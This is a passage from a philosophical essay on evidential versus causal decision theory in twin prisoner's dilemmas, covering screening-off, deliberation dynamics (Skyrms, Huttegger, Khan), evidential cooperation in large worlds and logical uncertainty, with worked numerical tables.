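| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.70 | 2.70 | defects |

Almost all the change is in *q*. An agent whose signal points to the first type doesn't expect to defect, so defecting would give it reason to think the signal was wrong. When the signal is right nine times out of ten, the signal and the act are equally good evidence of the agent's type, so if they disagree, the types are equally likely and *q* is 0.5. Self-knowledge of that quality therefore still leaves Δ at 0.39, more than half its original value.

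Δ falls smoothly as self-knowledge improves, but the EDT agent switches abruptly from cooperating to defecting when Δ reaches 1/3, which happens when *x* is 0.045 and *t* is about 0.924. An agent that is right about its type 92% of the time cooperates, and one that is right 93% of the time defects. Choosing the worse act near this threshold loses the agent very little, because the two acts are worth almost the same there. Still, incomplete self-knowledge can be enough to make an EDT agent defect. Huttegger makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where he thinks screening off need not be complete for an EDT agent's deliberation to end in taking both boxes.

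How accurate the signal must be to make an EDT agent defect depends on the stakes. At Lewis's stakes of a thousand dollars against a million, the agent cooperates whenever Δ exceeds 0.001. It defects only if the signal is wrong less than about once in 7,100 times.

How much correlation remains also depends on how consistently each type behaves. If the two types cooperate at rates of 0.99 and 0.01, a signal that is right 95% of the time leaves Δ at 0.82, and an EDT agent with the original payoffs defects only if the signal is right at least 99.5% of the time. If the first type always cooperates and the second never does, the agent's act reveals its type even when it contradicts the signal, so Δ is 1 for any signal that could be wrong. With a perfect signal, one of the acts has zero probability and Δ is undefined. Partial self-knowledge therefore reduces the correlation least when the agents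 are closest to being exact twins.

The earlier caveat about fixed rates still applies. The model fits an agent of Lewis's kind only if the agent's type affects what it does even after it has finished calculating.

### Many similar agents

A Δ of 0.01 and a Δ of zero lead to the same act when there is only one other agent, but they can lead to different acts when there are many. Suppose that cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 in total, that each of *n* similar agents would add 3 to it by cooperating, and that Δ is 0.01 for each of them. Cooperating then raises the amount the agent expects to receive from them by 0.03*n*. With 33 similar agents the increase is 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it would lose. With 34 it is 1.02, so an EDT agent cooperates. If Δ is exactly zero, the increase is zero for any *n*.

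In the two-type model, Δ is about 0.01 when the signal is right 99.86% of the time. An agent that knows itself that well would defect against one counterpart and cooperate with 34. An agent can have the same Δ without doubting its knowledge of its type. Suppose it is 98% confident that the premises of the screening-off argument hold for it, thinks Δ would be 0.5 if they didn't, and doesn't regard its act as evidence about whether they hold. Its Δ is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. With many similar agents, it is therefore not enough for the premises to be approximately or very probably true.

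Some writers think we are in a situation like this. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the idea that an agent has reason to help agents in distant parts of the universe who reason like it but have different values, because its choice to help is evidence that they will help too. Caspar Oesterheld makes the case for ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He argues that we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse, and that if we care what happens in other civilizations, we can cooperate with some of their inhabitants by taking their values into account. We and they can never affect each other, so any reason to cooperate has to come from similarity.

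According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, Oesterheld estimates that acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as if he, and the agents who share his values and whose decisions are strongly linked to his, had 1.5 to 5 times the resources. He gave this personal estimate in conversation, but it indicates how much could depend on whether Δ is zero.

The FAQ answers the common worry that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. It distinguishes two ways in which an agent's influence on each distant agent might be small ("influence" here doesn't require causation). If the agent is sure to shift each of them a little, the shifts add up. If it has a small chance of changing each one's decision, and these chances are reasonably independent, it can be confident of changing a great many decisions. Oesterheld compares this to a box of 1,000,000 balls. If each ball independently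 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls.

The worry keeps its force if the chances are fully correlated, so that the agent probably influences nobody but might influence everybody. The FAQ treats this as an unlikely view unless one is very confident of CDT. But the two-type model can also produce this correlation. If the agent's only remaining doubt is whether it has mistaken its type, and all the others share that type, then its chances of influencing each of them all depend on that doubt. For the agent with 34 counterparts, cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability that they are all of the cooperative type by about 0.0125. The expected gain is still 1.02, because expected values add up whether or not the chances are independent, but someone who distrusts long shots has more reason to distrust this one.

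A small remainder also needs a known sign. If Δ were 0.01 for half of the distant agents and −0.01 for the other half, the gains and losses would cancel however many agents there were.

### Whether similar agents share one's values

The sum over 34 agents left out something that matters in ECL, where agents care about what happens in places they will never see. Some of the agents whose decisions resemble ours may share our values. When one of them cooperates, it gives up something that we would also have valued in order to help agents who want something else. Suppose that this costs our values 1 each time, and that each cooperating agent with different values brings them 3. If *n*ₛ agents share our values and *n*ₒ don't, and the evidential differences for the two groups are Δₛ and Δₒ, cooperating pays when

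3*n*ₒΔₒ > 1 + *n*ₛΔₛ

With 1,000 agents in each group and a Δ of 0.01 for everyone, the gain is 30 and the loss is 11, so an EDT agent cooperates. If Δ is 0.3 for the agents who share our values, the gain is still 30 but the loss rises to 301, so the agent defects. It still defects in a larger universe, because with a million agents in each group the gain is 30,000 and the loss is 300,001.

This gives some force to DiGiovanni's (2025) doubts about ECL in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He is sceptical that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making under which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In a note linking to the post, he writes that he drafted it a while earlier and that it basically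 holds up.

Jim Buhler defends a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) and credits DiGiovanni with making the case better. Buhler argues that when two agents' decisions are linked, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture. An origin that shapes how agents decide probably also shapes what they value. He compares such agents to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which are much more likely to be related than to have evolved separately into the same form. The agents linked to us would then mostly want what we want, or have values we could hardly predict.

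Buhler also thinks links between decisions are fragile. The same woman might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presented it, so even two versions of her from different days might not be linked. But he simplifies by treating two decisions as either linked or not. If links come in degrees, fragility lowers Δ without making it zero, and a large enough population can make up for that. In a footnote, he grants that the gains might be fairly large even if very few of the linked agents have different values, provided there are enough of them. By the inequality above, this holds only if agents who share our values don't grow in number at the same rate, or if their Δ is not too much higher.

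Self-knowledge may affect the two groups unequally. An agent usually knows its values better than its habits of reasoning. If Δₛ were higher only because of shared values, an agent that knew its values would already have taken them into account, and Δₛ should fall. But if agents with a common origin also share ways of reasoning that they can't observe in themselves, as Buhler's argument suggests, Δₛ could stay high even after careful introspection.

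In reply to doubts about ECL, the FAQ allows that agents may fall into separate clusters, with links inside each cluster and none between them. But it suggests that the values of even a narrow set of partners might represent those of a larger set, such as all civilizations that arose by evolution. Buhler rejects this sort of assumption because he thinks that whatever links two agents' decisions also makes their values unusual in the same way.

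Another reply depends less on the agents having similar values. Distant agents have very different acts available, and it may be unclear which count as cooperating, but they could all still face the same abstract decision of whether to commit from now on to benefiting the combined values of everyone who takes part in ECL. The FAQ presents this commitment as natural enough for many different agents to think of, and concludes that uncertainty about the details makes ECL less valuable but not irrelevant. It also mentions unpublished work that argues the opposite.

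A sceptic can answer that screening off becomes a problem again when the agent has to keep the commitment. Suppose the agent faces a concrete act that would help others but set back its own values somewhat, and it knows it never made itself into an agent that reliably keeps such commitments. Performing the act now is then no evidence that it did so earlier, and so no evidence that other agents did so when they faced the abstract decision. At most, the act is evidence about agents who face a similar concrete choice, and there may be far fewer of those.

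Distant agents may also know different amounts about one another. The FAQ gives the example of superintelligences that already know all our actions. Their choices would give them no evidence about ours, even if our choices still gave us evidence about theirs. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden therefore looks for a joint policy that depends on how much influence each agent believes it has on the others. An agent that knew all of *K* would believe it had no influence, while a less self-aware agent that resembled it might still see a reason to cooperate.

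## Whether deliberation ends with act and evidence independent

In the two-type model, the agent receives its signal before it starts to deliberate, and the signal never improves. But self-knowledge can also grow during deliberation. In one version of Eells's argument, the agent keeps recalculating in light of the act it is leaning towards, and each new leaning is also evidence about an agent that reasons as it does. Eells and Jeffrey both expected this process to end with Δ at or very close to zero. Brian Skyrms modelled the process in 1982 and again in a 1984 book, and found that it can stop with Δ still well away from zero.

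### Skyrms's model

Skyrms was discussing Newcomb's problem. The example below applies his model to the twin dilemma, with illustrative numbers. Let *d* be the probability the agent currently assigns to defecting once it finishes deliberating. The agent is undecided when *d* is 0.5 and has made up its mind when *d* is 0 or 1.

Huttegger presents the model as a rule for how *d* changes and an assumption about Δ. Under the rule, the agent moves towards whichever act currently looks better, at a rate proportional to the difference in expected value. This makes sense if the agent expects to choose the better act and takes the current values as its best estimate of the final ones. In the twin dilemma, the expected value of defecting exceeds that of cooperating by 1 − 3Δ, so the agent moves towards cooperating while Δ is above 1/3 and towards defecting while Δ is below it.

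If deliberation told the agent only which act it was likely to perform, *p* and *q* would not change. An agent that started with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1 would go on finding cooperation better until it was certain to cooperate. But Eells held that a deliberating agent also learns about its own beliefs and desires, which should bring *p* and *q* together. Skyrms therefore assumes that Δ shrinks continuously to zero as the agent approaches certainty about what it will do, whichever act that is. A simple formula with this property is

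Δ = 3.2*d*(1 − *d*)

| *d* | Δ | Value of cooperating minus value of defecting | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.54 | moves towards defecting |
| 0.118 | 0.33 | 0 | stays where it is |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.02 | moves towards cooperating |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.40 | moves towards cooperating |
| 0.882 | 0.33 | 0 | stays where it is |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.54 | moves towards defecting |

Deliberation comes to rest where Δ is 1/3, at *d* of about 0.118 and 0.882. The lower point is stable, because an agent on either side of it moves back towards it. The upper point is unstable, and an agent slightly to either side of it moves away, down to 0.118 or up to certain defection. An undecided agent therefore settles at 0.118, leaning strongly towards cooperation. It can't become any surer of cooperating, because greater certainty would lower Δ and make defecting look better. Skyrms, quoted by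 Huttegger, says the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts."

The exact formula matters little. Suppose that in the two-type model the agent is unsure what it will do only because it is unsure of its type. If it gives the first type probability *t*, then *d* is 0.9 − 0.8*t*, and the earlier expression for Δ becomes 1 − 0.09/(*d*(1 − *d*)). Δ is again greatest when the agent is undecided, and it falls to zero at *d* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, where the agent is certain of its type. It equals 1/3 at about 0.16 and 0.84, and an agent that started undecided would stop at 0.16. The stopping point also doesn't depend on how fast the agent adjusts. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, reports Skyrms's result that a resting point for one reasonable rule of adjustment is a resting point for all of them. A reasonable rule here is one that raises the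 probability only of acts that look better than the agent's present mixture of leanings.

If an agent stops at 0.118, Harper suggests treating that resting point as the best estimate of how it would act if forced to choose, so it would cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. Huttegger says that both acts are then arguably permissible under EDT. Cooperating is never permissible under CDT, so the two theories still disagree, contrary to what Eells and Jeffrey had hoped. An evidentialist who wants similar agents to cooperate may be content with this result, because if both agents stop at this point and act on it, each can expect about 1.76, whereas two agents who reason their way to certain defection get 0.

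### Eells's appeal to urgency

According to Huttegger, Eells's 1984 reply kept the assumption that Δ vanishes as the agent nears certainty but gave up Skyrms's rule of movement. Eells thought it natural for an agent to be almost certain of one act or the other by the moment of choice. In his model, the agent also has an attitude to how urgently it needs to act, and an agent that wants to decide soon avoids indecision late in its deliberation. He argued that an EDT agent of this kind ends up taking both boxes.

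Huttegger objects that this changes the theory it was meant to defend. EDT calculates expected values from preferences that don't include whether someone dawdles or hurries. If dawdling or hurrying helps decide which act the agent chooses, the agent is following a new theory that includes parts of EDT. A disadvantage of delay that is the same whichever act the agent settles on gives it no reason to prefer defecting, so including that disadvantage in the expected values would not answer the objection.

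He also doubts, in a footnote, that urgency alone would lead an agent to take two boxes rather than one. The twin dilemma supports this doubt. An agent whose deliberation has settled on a 0.118 probability of defecting is closer to certain cooperation than to certain defection. To reach certain defection, it would have to pass through the whole range in which cooperating looks better, by as much as 1.4 in the middle. An agent in a hurry would more naturally treat its 88% probability of cooperating as good enough and cooperate.

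### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule of movement but drops the link between Δ and *d*. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to equate the end of deliberation with certainty about the act, since an agent could learn everything about its attitudes and still be undecided. Skyrms's agent stops deliberating while its act still provides evidence, so it doesn't yet have the fully informed metatickle that Eells had in mind.

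In Huttegger's own model, *p* and *q* change by a separate process, the *independence dynamics*. While *p* is greater than *q*, *p* falls and *q* rises, and once they are equal they stay equal. This happens whichever act the agent leans towards, even when the two acts look equally good.

The table compares the two models for an agent that starts undecided, with *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1. In each round, *d* changes by a tenth of the difference in expected value. In the two right-hand columns, Δ also shrinks by a fifth each round.

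| Round | *d*, if Δ depends on *d* | Δ | *d*, if Δ falls by itself | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

For the first few rounds both agents lean more and more towards cooperating. Skyrms's agent then stops, while the other reverses direction in the fourth round, when Δ drops just below 1/3, and is certain to defect by the seventeenth. Huttegger shows that in Newcomb's problem every smooth process with these features ends with the agent certain to take both boxes, provided nothing else influences the process.

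He defends the model by asking why a rational agent should stop thinking just because two acts currently have the same expected value. As long as *p* and *q* differ, further reflection may turn up something relevant. Even if the independence dynamics did pause at a tie, he argues, the agent's indecision would be fragile, because a slight drop in Δ would make the causalist's choice look better and restart deliberation. This holds in his model, but in Skyrms's model nothing can lower Δ without changing *d*, and if *d* changes, the agent returns to where it was. The disagreement is over whether an agent can learn anything about itself besides which way it is leaning.

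The outcome also depends on when the agent acts. If Δ lost only a fiftieth of its size each round, the agent would be certain of cooperating by the fourth round, but Δ would not drop below 1/3 until the forty-fourth. An agent that acted as soon as it was certain would therefore cooperate well before Δ fell that far. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, points out that deliberation in this framework doesn't end just because the probability of an act has reached 1. That is reasonable for Huttegger's ideal agent, which can think for as long as it likes without penalty, but less reasonable for two people with limited time to decide.

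Huttegger does not claim that Δ always reaches zero. Deliberation can cycle without producing information, and it may not reach the hidden influences that, in his terms, keep an agent from acting with integrity.

### What twins can learn by thinking longer

His conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that reflection keeps lowering Δ until it is below the threshold, whatever the agent is inclined to do. This is plausible for some similar agents, such as the sisters who share a strong desire for approval. Either of them could discover how strong the desire is by remembering how she behaved at school, without first leaning towards cooperation or defection. The discovery would lower Δ at a rate that doesn't depend on her inclination, as in Huttegger's model.

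Suppose, though, that two similar agents have both reached 0.118 and each knows that the other has. If one of them now cooperates, it can learn only about how the other gets from a leaning to an act, because it already knew that the other was leaning towards cooperation. If each decides privately, such as by tossing its own coin, their acts are independent at this point. Δ is then zero, and an EDT agent that realises this will go on to defect. In this case Huttegger is right that Skyrms's agent stopped too soon.

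But the agents may settle such things in the same way. Perhaps the same teacher taught both of them to go with their stronger inclination when the arguments balance, or perhaps both tend to give in to whatever they thought of last. An agent's cooperation would then still be evidence that the other cooperates, and the agent might be able to discover the habit only by seeing what it does. Ahmed relied on this kind of resemblance, and further reflection on beliefs and desires would not remove it.

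There is a proof that an agent facing an exact twin cannot come to believe, by deliberating, that the two might act differently. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) uses the example of a "nice demon" who has predicted the agent's act and rewards the agent if the prediction is correct. The agent gives a wrong prediction zero probability, just as an agent facing an exact twin gives zero probability to their acting differently. Suppose the agent with the twin gives away a bet that pays $1 if the twins act differently, because it considers the bet worthless. If deliberation later raised its probability that they act differently to 0.05, it would consider five cents a fair price for buying the bet back. It would then have lost five cents however the twins acted. A coherent agent never accepts a certain loss, so its deliberation can't raise the probability from zero.

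So *p* stays at 1 and *q* at 0 for as long as the agent gives both acts some probability. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 0 throughout, and by Skyrms's rule of movement the agent becomes certain to cooperate. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous way of deliberating can make evidential and causal values converge from every starting point. The independence dynamics can't be an exception, because it could lower Δ for exact twins only by giving some probability to an outcome that the agent had ruled out.

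In a note, Skyrms leaves the defender of EDT one reply, that certain special kinds of rational agent may not start with such probabilities. That may be a fair restriction in the nice demon's case. It is harder to accept for exact twins, because the agent would have to doubt that its twin will match it, and the description of the case guarantees the match. The agent could instead be certain from the start which act it will perform, but then either *p* or *q* would be undefined.

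A more general difficulty for all these models is that an intelligent agent could see where its deliberation was heading. Harper makes a related complaint about one of Skyrms's later models, in which players of a game adjust their leanings in stages. In one of his examples, the player who moves second settles on its act after one stage, so the first player has nothing more to learn about it. Yet the first player's probability of making the obviously best move rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and so on. Harper says such models need a rule for taking short cuts.

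An agent that understood the independence dynamics could also skip the long stretch of near-certain cooperation. Knowing that Δ would eventually fall below 1/3, it would conclude at once that it was going to defect. But it would have to know in advance that further thought would lower Δ, which an evidentialist who cooperates in the twin dilemma will dispute.

### Twins who want to act differently

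Independence settles the twin dilemma only because defecting is dominant. When no act is dominant, *p* and *q* can become equal without giving the agent a clear answer. Khan shows this with the Death in Damascus puzzle. Tomorrow, Death will wait for Tereza in the city where he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. Death is a reliable predictor, so as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer.

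Two similar agents can be in the same position without a predictor. Suppose each of them wants a beach to itself and must choose between a near one and a far one. Having a beach to oneself is worth 10, and the trip to the far beach costs 1:

| | The other goes to the near beach | The other goes to the far beach |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent goes to the near beach** | 0 | 10 |
| **The agent goes to the far beach** | 9 | −1 |

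Let *u* be the probability that the other agent goes to the far beach given that the agent goes to the near one, and *v* the probability that the other goes to the far beach given that the agent does too. For similar agents, *v* is greater than *u*. An EDT agent values the near beach at 10*u* and the far beach at 9 − 10*v*, so it is indifferent when *u* + *v* = 0.9. It prefers the near beach if the sum is higher and the far beach if the sum is lower.

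Huttegger requires only that the two probabilities approach each other and leaves their exact path open. Khan considers what she calls the *shortest path*, on which both move by equal amounts until they meet at their average. Her reason is that in Tereza's case both starting probabilities reflect how reliable Death is, so neither has a better claim to stay where it is. But on this path *u* + *v* never changes, so the agent can never cross the line between preferring one beach and preferring the other. The end of deliberation depends entirely on where it began:

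| Start | Sum | End | Value of the near beach at the end | Value of the far beach at the end | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.9 | 1.0 | both 0.5 | 5 | 4 | the near beach |
| *u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.7 | 0.8 | both 0.4 | 4 | 5 | the far beach |
| *u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.8 | 0.9 | both 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | either, with its original leaning unchanged |

In the twin dilemma, the acts are equally good when the difference between *p* and *q* is 1/3. Any path on which this difference shrinks to zero must cross that line, so an agent that reaches independence prefers defecting wherever it started. Khan proves the same for every two-act, two-state problem with the payoff structure of Newcomb's problem. She finds that the framework, combined with the shortest path, gives no resolute answer for problems like Death in Damascus.

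It doesn't reliably agree with CDT either. A CDT agent at the beach that kept *u* at 0.1 and *v* at 0.9, and took its own leaning as evidence about the other agent, would settle on a probability of about 0.44 of going to the far beach. At that point it thinks the other agent is 45% likely to go there, and both beaches look equally good. To reach the same state, the EDT agent would have to leave the shortest path, and its leaning would have to reach 0.44 just as its act stopped being evidence and the two beaches looked equally good. Khan thinks a reconciliation that depends on such exact timing looks forced.

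The shortest path is a less natural assumption for twins than for Tereza. When an agent in the two-type model learns its type, it also learns something about the other agent, so *p* and *q* both go to 0.9 or both go to 0.1 instead of meeting at their average of 0.5. If an agent in the beach case learns that its type usually goes to the far beach, it should go to the near one, and an agent of the opposite type should do the reverse. But if both agents reason like this, neither type behaves as expected, and they may well meet on the same beach. So dropping the shortest-path assumption still doesn't give twins a stable answer.

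Agents that follow the shortest path have a similar problem. If both start with *u* at 0.1 and *v* at 0.9, both go to the near beach and get 0, although each ends its deliberation thinking there is a 50% chance that the other is at the far beach. Each has stopped treating its act as evidence without noticing that the other has just reasoned the same way. A mistake of this sort would not change the choice in the twin dilemma, but here each agent misses out on the 9 it could have had by making the longer trip alone.

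More self-knowledge would not help a CDT agent in such a game. Skyrms describes a "mean demon" who always predicts the agent's act correctly. The agent loses 50 if it performs one act and 100 if it performs the other, but it would have lost nothing by performing the act it didn't choose. No assignment of probabilities lets the agent be certain both that it will choose the act with the higher causal expected value and how it would break a tie. If it is certain of the first but not the second, it must give a probability of 2/3 to the act that loses 50 and 1/3 to the other. A CDT agent that faces an exact twin at the beach must likewise give the far beach a probability of 0.45, and it can't know which beach it will choose until it has broken the tie.

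## Knowing one's reasons without knowing what they imply

A CDT agent at the beach can know its beliefs, desires and rule of choice and still not know where it will go until it breaks the tie. Agents that face no tie often don't know what they will do either, because they can know all of *K* without having yet worked out what *K* leads them to do. Similarly, someone who has read every price on a long restaurant bill and knows how to add may have little idea of the total.

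This probably gives evidentialists their strongest reply to step 4 of the screening-off argument. If two agents reason alike, each learns the conclusion of their shared reasoning from its own choice. An agent can know where that reasoning starts without knowing the conclusion in advance, so its choice can still be evidence about the other agent.

### Calculators on Mars and Venus

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 forum post, Yudkowsky imagines a calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state of each machine but hasn't done the multiplication. By the standard rules for reasoning about causes, she should treat the two displays as independent, because she already knows everything that could influence either of them. But if she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude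 that the one on Venus does too.

Yudkowsky infers that she is still missing something the machines have in common, namely the result of the calculation. Her uncertainty about the result works much like uncertainty about a common cause, even if the machines are slightly unreliable. If two calculators out of three show 56,088 and the other shows 56,086, she will probably decide that the right answer is 56,088 and that the odd one out made a mistake. (Yudkowsky goes on to propose a rule of choice much like FDT, but an evidentialist can accept the example without accepting the rule.)

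An agent in a twin dilemma is in the observer's position, except that it is also one of the calculators. The derivation of step 4 dropped the act *A* from P(*c* | *A*, *K*), where *c* is a state of the common causes. That is reasonable if *c* is an upbringing or a teacher, but not if *c* is the answer that *K* leads to and the agent hasn't worked it out. Such an agent gets evidence of the answer by seeing what it does, so *A* has to stay in the formula, and *p* and *q* can differ.

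Which premise is false depends on what counts as a cause. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the dependence between similar agents could be logical and need no common cause, which would make premise 1 false. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) also describes "non-causal logical constraints" between an agent's act and its surroundings, which arise easily when others base their acts on information about how the agent decides. One could instead treat the similarity as an abstract common cause. If this cause includes the answer that both agents are working towards, premise 1 can be true but premise 2 is false, because the answer follows from *K* and doesn't influence the act by changing *K*.

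A defender of the screening-off argument can point out that standard probability theory doesn't allow this sort of ignorance. It gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what one knows, so an agent that knew *K* and never made mistakes would already know its act. No actual agent meets this standard, though. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai assumes that an agent has some mathematical intuition that gives it beliefs about claims it can't prove, and he calls the proper treatment of such uncertainty an open problem. The evidentialist's reply therefore needs probabilities that the standard theory doesn't supply. But people use such probabilities all the time, as when they guess that a long bill comes to more than £100.

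### Inputs, rule and output

An agent might know three separate things about its own reasoning: the *inputs* (its beliefs and desires), the *rule* (the procedure it applies to them), and the *output* (the act that results).

| | A calculator | The smoker | An agent with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | 123 and 456 | her urge to smoke and her beliefs about cancer | the payoffs and its beliefs about the twin |
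| **Rule** | multiplication | EDT | EDT |
| **Output** | 56,088 | smoke or abstain | cooperate or defect |

*K* contains the inputs and the rule but not the output. The tickle defence, as Huttegger describes it, relies on introspecting the inputs. Knowing the inputs is enough for the smoker, because the lesion is connected to her urge. If she found a new way of reasoning about smoking and changed her mind, her chance of having the lesion would stay the same.

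An agent with a twin wants to know the twin's output, but it can't work this out from the inputs without doing the reasoning. Newcomb's problem is similar. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts the tickle defence for smoking but doubts that it works for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts an act rather than an inclination. Similarly, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says the defence can fail if the agent thinks it belongs to a class of agents that use a similar decision procedure. Twin dilemmas meet this condition by definition.

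An evidentialist can therefore smoke and still cooperate. Unlike Ahmed's reply, which relies on resemblances that the agents' beliefs and desires don't capture, this one works even if *K* captures every resemblance between the agents, provided that neither has yet worked out what *K* implies.

The forum post's imagined law of physics, which affects both gum-chewing and the number of planets, was meant to show EDT going wrong about logical facts even after allowing for the tickle defence. The example fails because the law would affect only the agent's inputs, and the number of planets doesn't depend on the outcome of the agent's reasoning.

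The same post questions whether EDT needs a special extension to cover logical facts. An agent that learns from experience and conditions on its own acts will revise its beliefs about any logical facts those acts reveal, unless someone deliberately builds it not to. The post also considers an agent that usually follows its conclusion but sometimes acts on impulse instead. On this view, the agent should treat itself as deciding what to conclude, so only correlations with its conclusion matter, even though its impulses might be correlated with many other things.

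### How much agreement is enough

Suppose both agents know *K* but haven't finished reasoning. As far as either can tell, its own output is equally likely to be cooperation or defection, and the two outputs will agree with probability *a*. Then:

- *p* = *a*
- *q* = 1 − *a*
- Δ = 2*a* − 1

If *a* is 0.8, Δ is 0.6. Cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting is worth 0.6, so an EDT agent cooperates even though both agents know *K* completely. It cooperates whenever *a* is above 2/3, the same threshold that Lewis calculated for a replica's reliability. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also uses a match of 80% to illustrate partial similarity, and its FDT agent cooperates only if the match is close enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

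The value of *a* depends on how much of their reasoning the agents share. Wei Dai describes several ways in which two programs might be related. One program may use a different method that always gives the same output as the other's, or it may give the same output for only some inputs. Suppose two agents are certain to agree on a share *s* of the problems they might face and decide independently on the rest, and neither can tell which kind of problem this is. On problems where they decide independently, they still agree half the time by luck, so:

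- *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2
- Δ = 2*a* − 1 = *s*

Δ is then the probability that the two agents are running the same computation. An EDT agent cooperates if this probability is above 1/3. In this model, agents who agree 80% of the time share their reasoning on only 60% of problems.

Alternatively, both agents may attempt the same reasoning but make mistakes, like the unreliable calculators. If each independently gets the wrong answer with probability *e*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*² and Δ = (1 − 2*e*)². If *e* = 0.1, then *a* = 0.82 and Δ = 0.64. These figures match the two-type model because the right answer plays the same role here as the type did there. An EDT agent cooperates as long as each agent's error rate is below about 21%.

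This case differs from the two-type model, where an agent could learn its own type before it began to reason, from a warm feeling towards the other agent. Here the agent has to do at least some of the reasoning to learn anything about the answer.

### Working out the answer before acting

An agent that accepts this model can quickly note that *a* is 0.8, calculate that cooperating is worth more, and conclude that it will cooperate. Once it does, the two outputs are no longer equally likely, and the agent seems to know before acting what its act was supposed to reveal.

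What happens to Δ depends on what the agent is still unsure about. Let *m* be the probability it now gives to cooperating. Suppose that, with probability *s*, whatever settles its choice from here on will settle the other agent's choice in the same way. Otherwise, the other agent decides independently and also cooperates with probability *m*. Then:

- *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*
- *q* = (1 − *s*)*m*
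- Δ = *s*

*m* has cancelled out. With *s* at 0.6, an agent can become nearly certain of either act without any change in Δ:

| Probability of cooperating (*m*) | *p* | *q* | Δ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.396 | 0.6 | 1.99 | 1.19 |

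Skyrms assumed that Δ shrinks to zero as the agent approaches certainty about its act. In this model, Δ shrinks only if the agent resolves the doubts it shares with the other agent and is left with doubts of its own. In the top row, the agent is 99% sure it will defect, yet cooperating still looks better by 0.8. An EDT agent that noticed this would have good reason to revise its prediction.

Suppose the preliminary calculation favours cooperating, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the agent will press the wrong button. A slip by the agent doesn't make a slip by its twin any more or less likely, so *s* is zero and, according to EDT, the agent should defect. But this thought is a further piece of reasoning, and a twin who reasons the same way will have it too. If the agent acts on it, the agent's output is not the result of the preliminary calculation.

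The evidentialist can use this to defend the original conclusion. After the preliminary calculation, the agent must still decide whether to stick with cooperation or switch, and so must its twin. If they are 80% likely to decide alike, and the agent can't yet tell which it will choose, then Δ is again 0.6 and sticking is better. In general, a preliminary result screens off the act only if the agents don't share the rest of the reasoning.

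A faster machine could do the whole calculation first and tell the agent the result. But the announcement would be a new input, and the machine would have to predict how the agent responds to it. If the twin hears no announcement, the two agents no longer face quite the same problem, and *a* may well be lower. One could also avoid the difficulty by building an agent that can never foresee its own act, but that changes the agent and leaves open what ordinary agents should do.

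### The argument applied to itself

*Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) introduced *superrationality*, the idea that people who reason equally well can expect to reach the same conclusion and should choose with that in mind. This ought to hold for conclusions about decision theory too. Suppose two exact twins are each considering the screening-off argument for the first time. If they accept it, they both defect and get 0 each, whereas if they reject it, they both cooperate and get 2 each. If the agents are merely similar and their verdicts agree 80% of the time, an agent can expect 0.6 if it accepts the argument and 1.4 if it rejects it.

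A sceptic may rightly reply that being worse off for accepting an argument is no reason to think it invalid. But applying the argument to itself also raises a problem that doesn't depend on whether accepting it leaves anyone worse off. An agent still assessing the argument would get evidence of the other's verdict from its own act, as in the earlier case of types that differ over the argument. At that stage, the argument's conclusion is false of this agent, even if it would be true of one that had made up its mind long ago.

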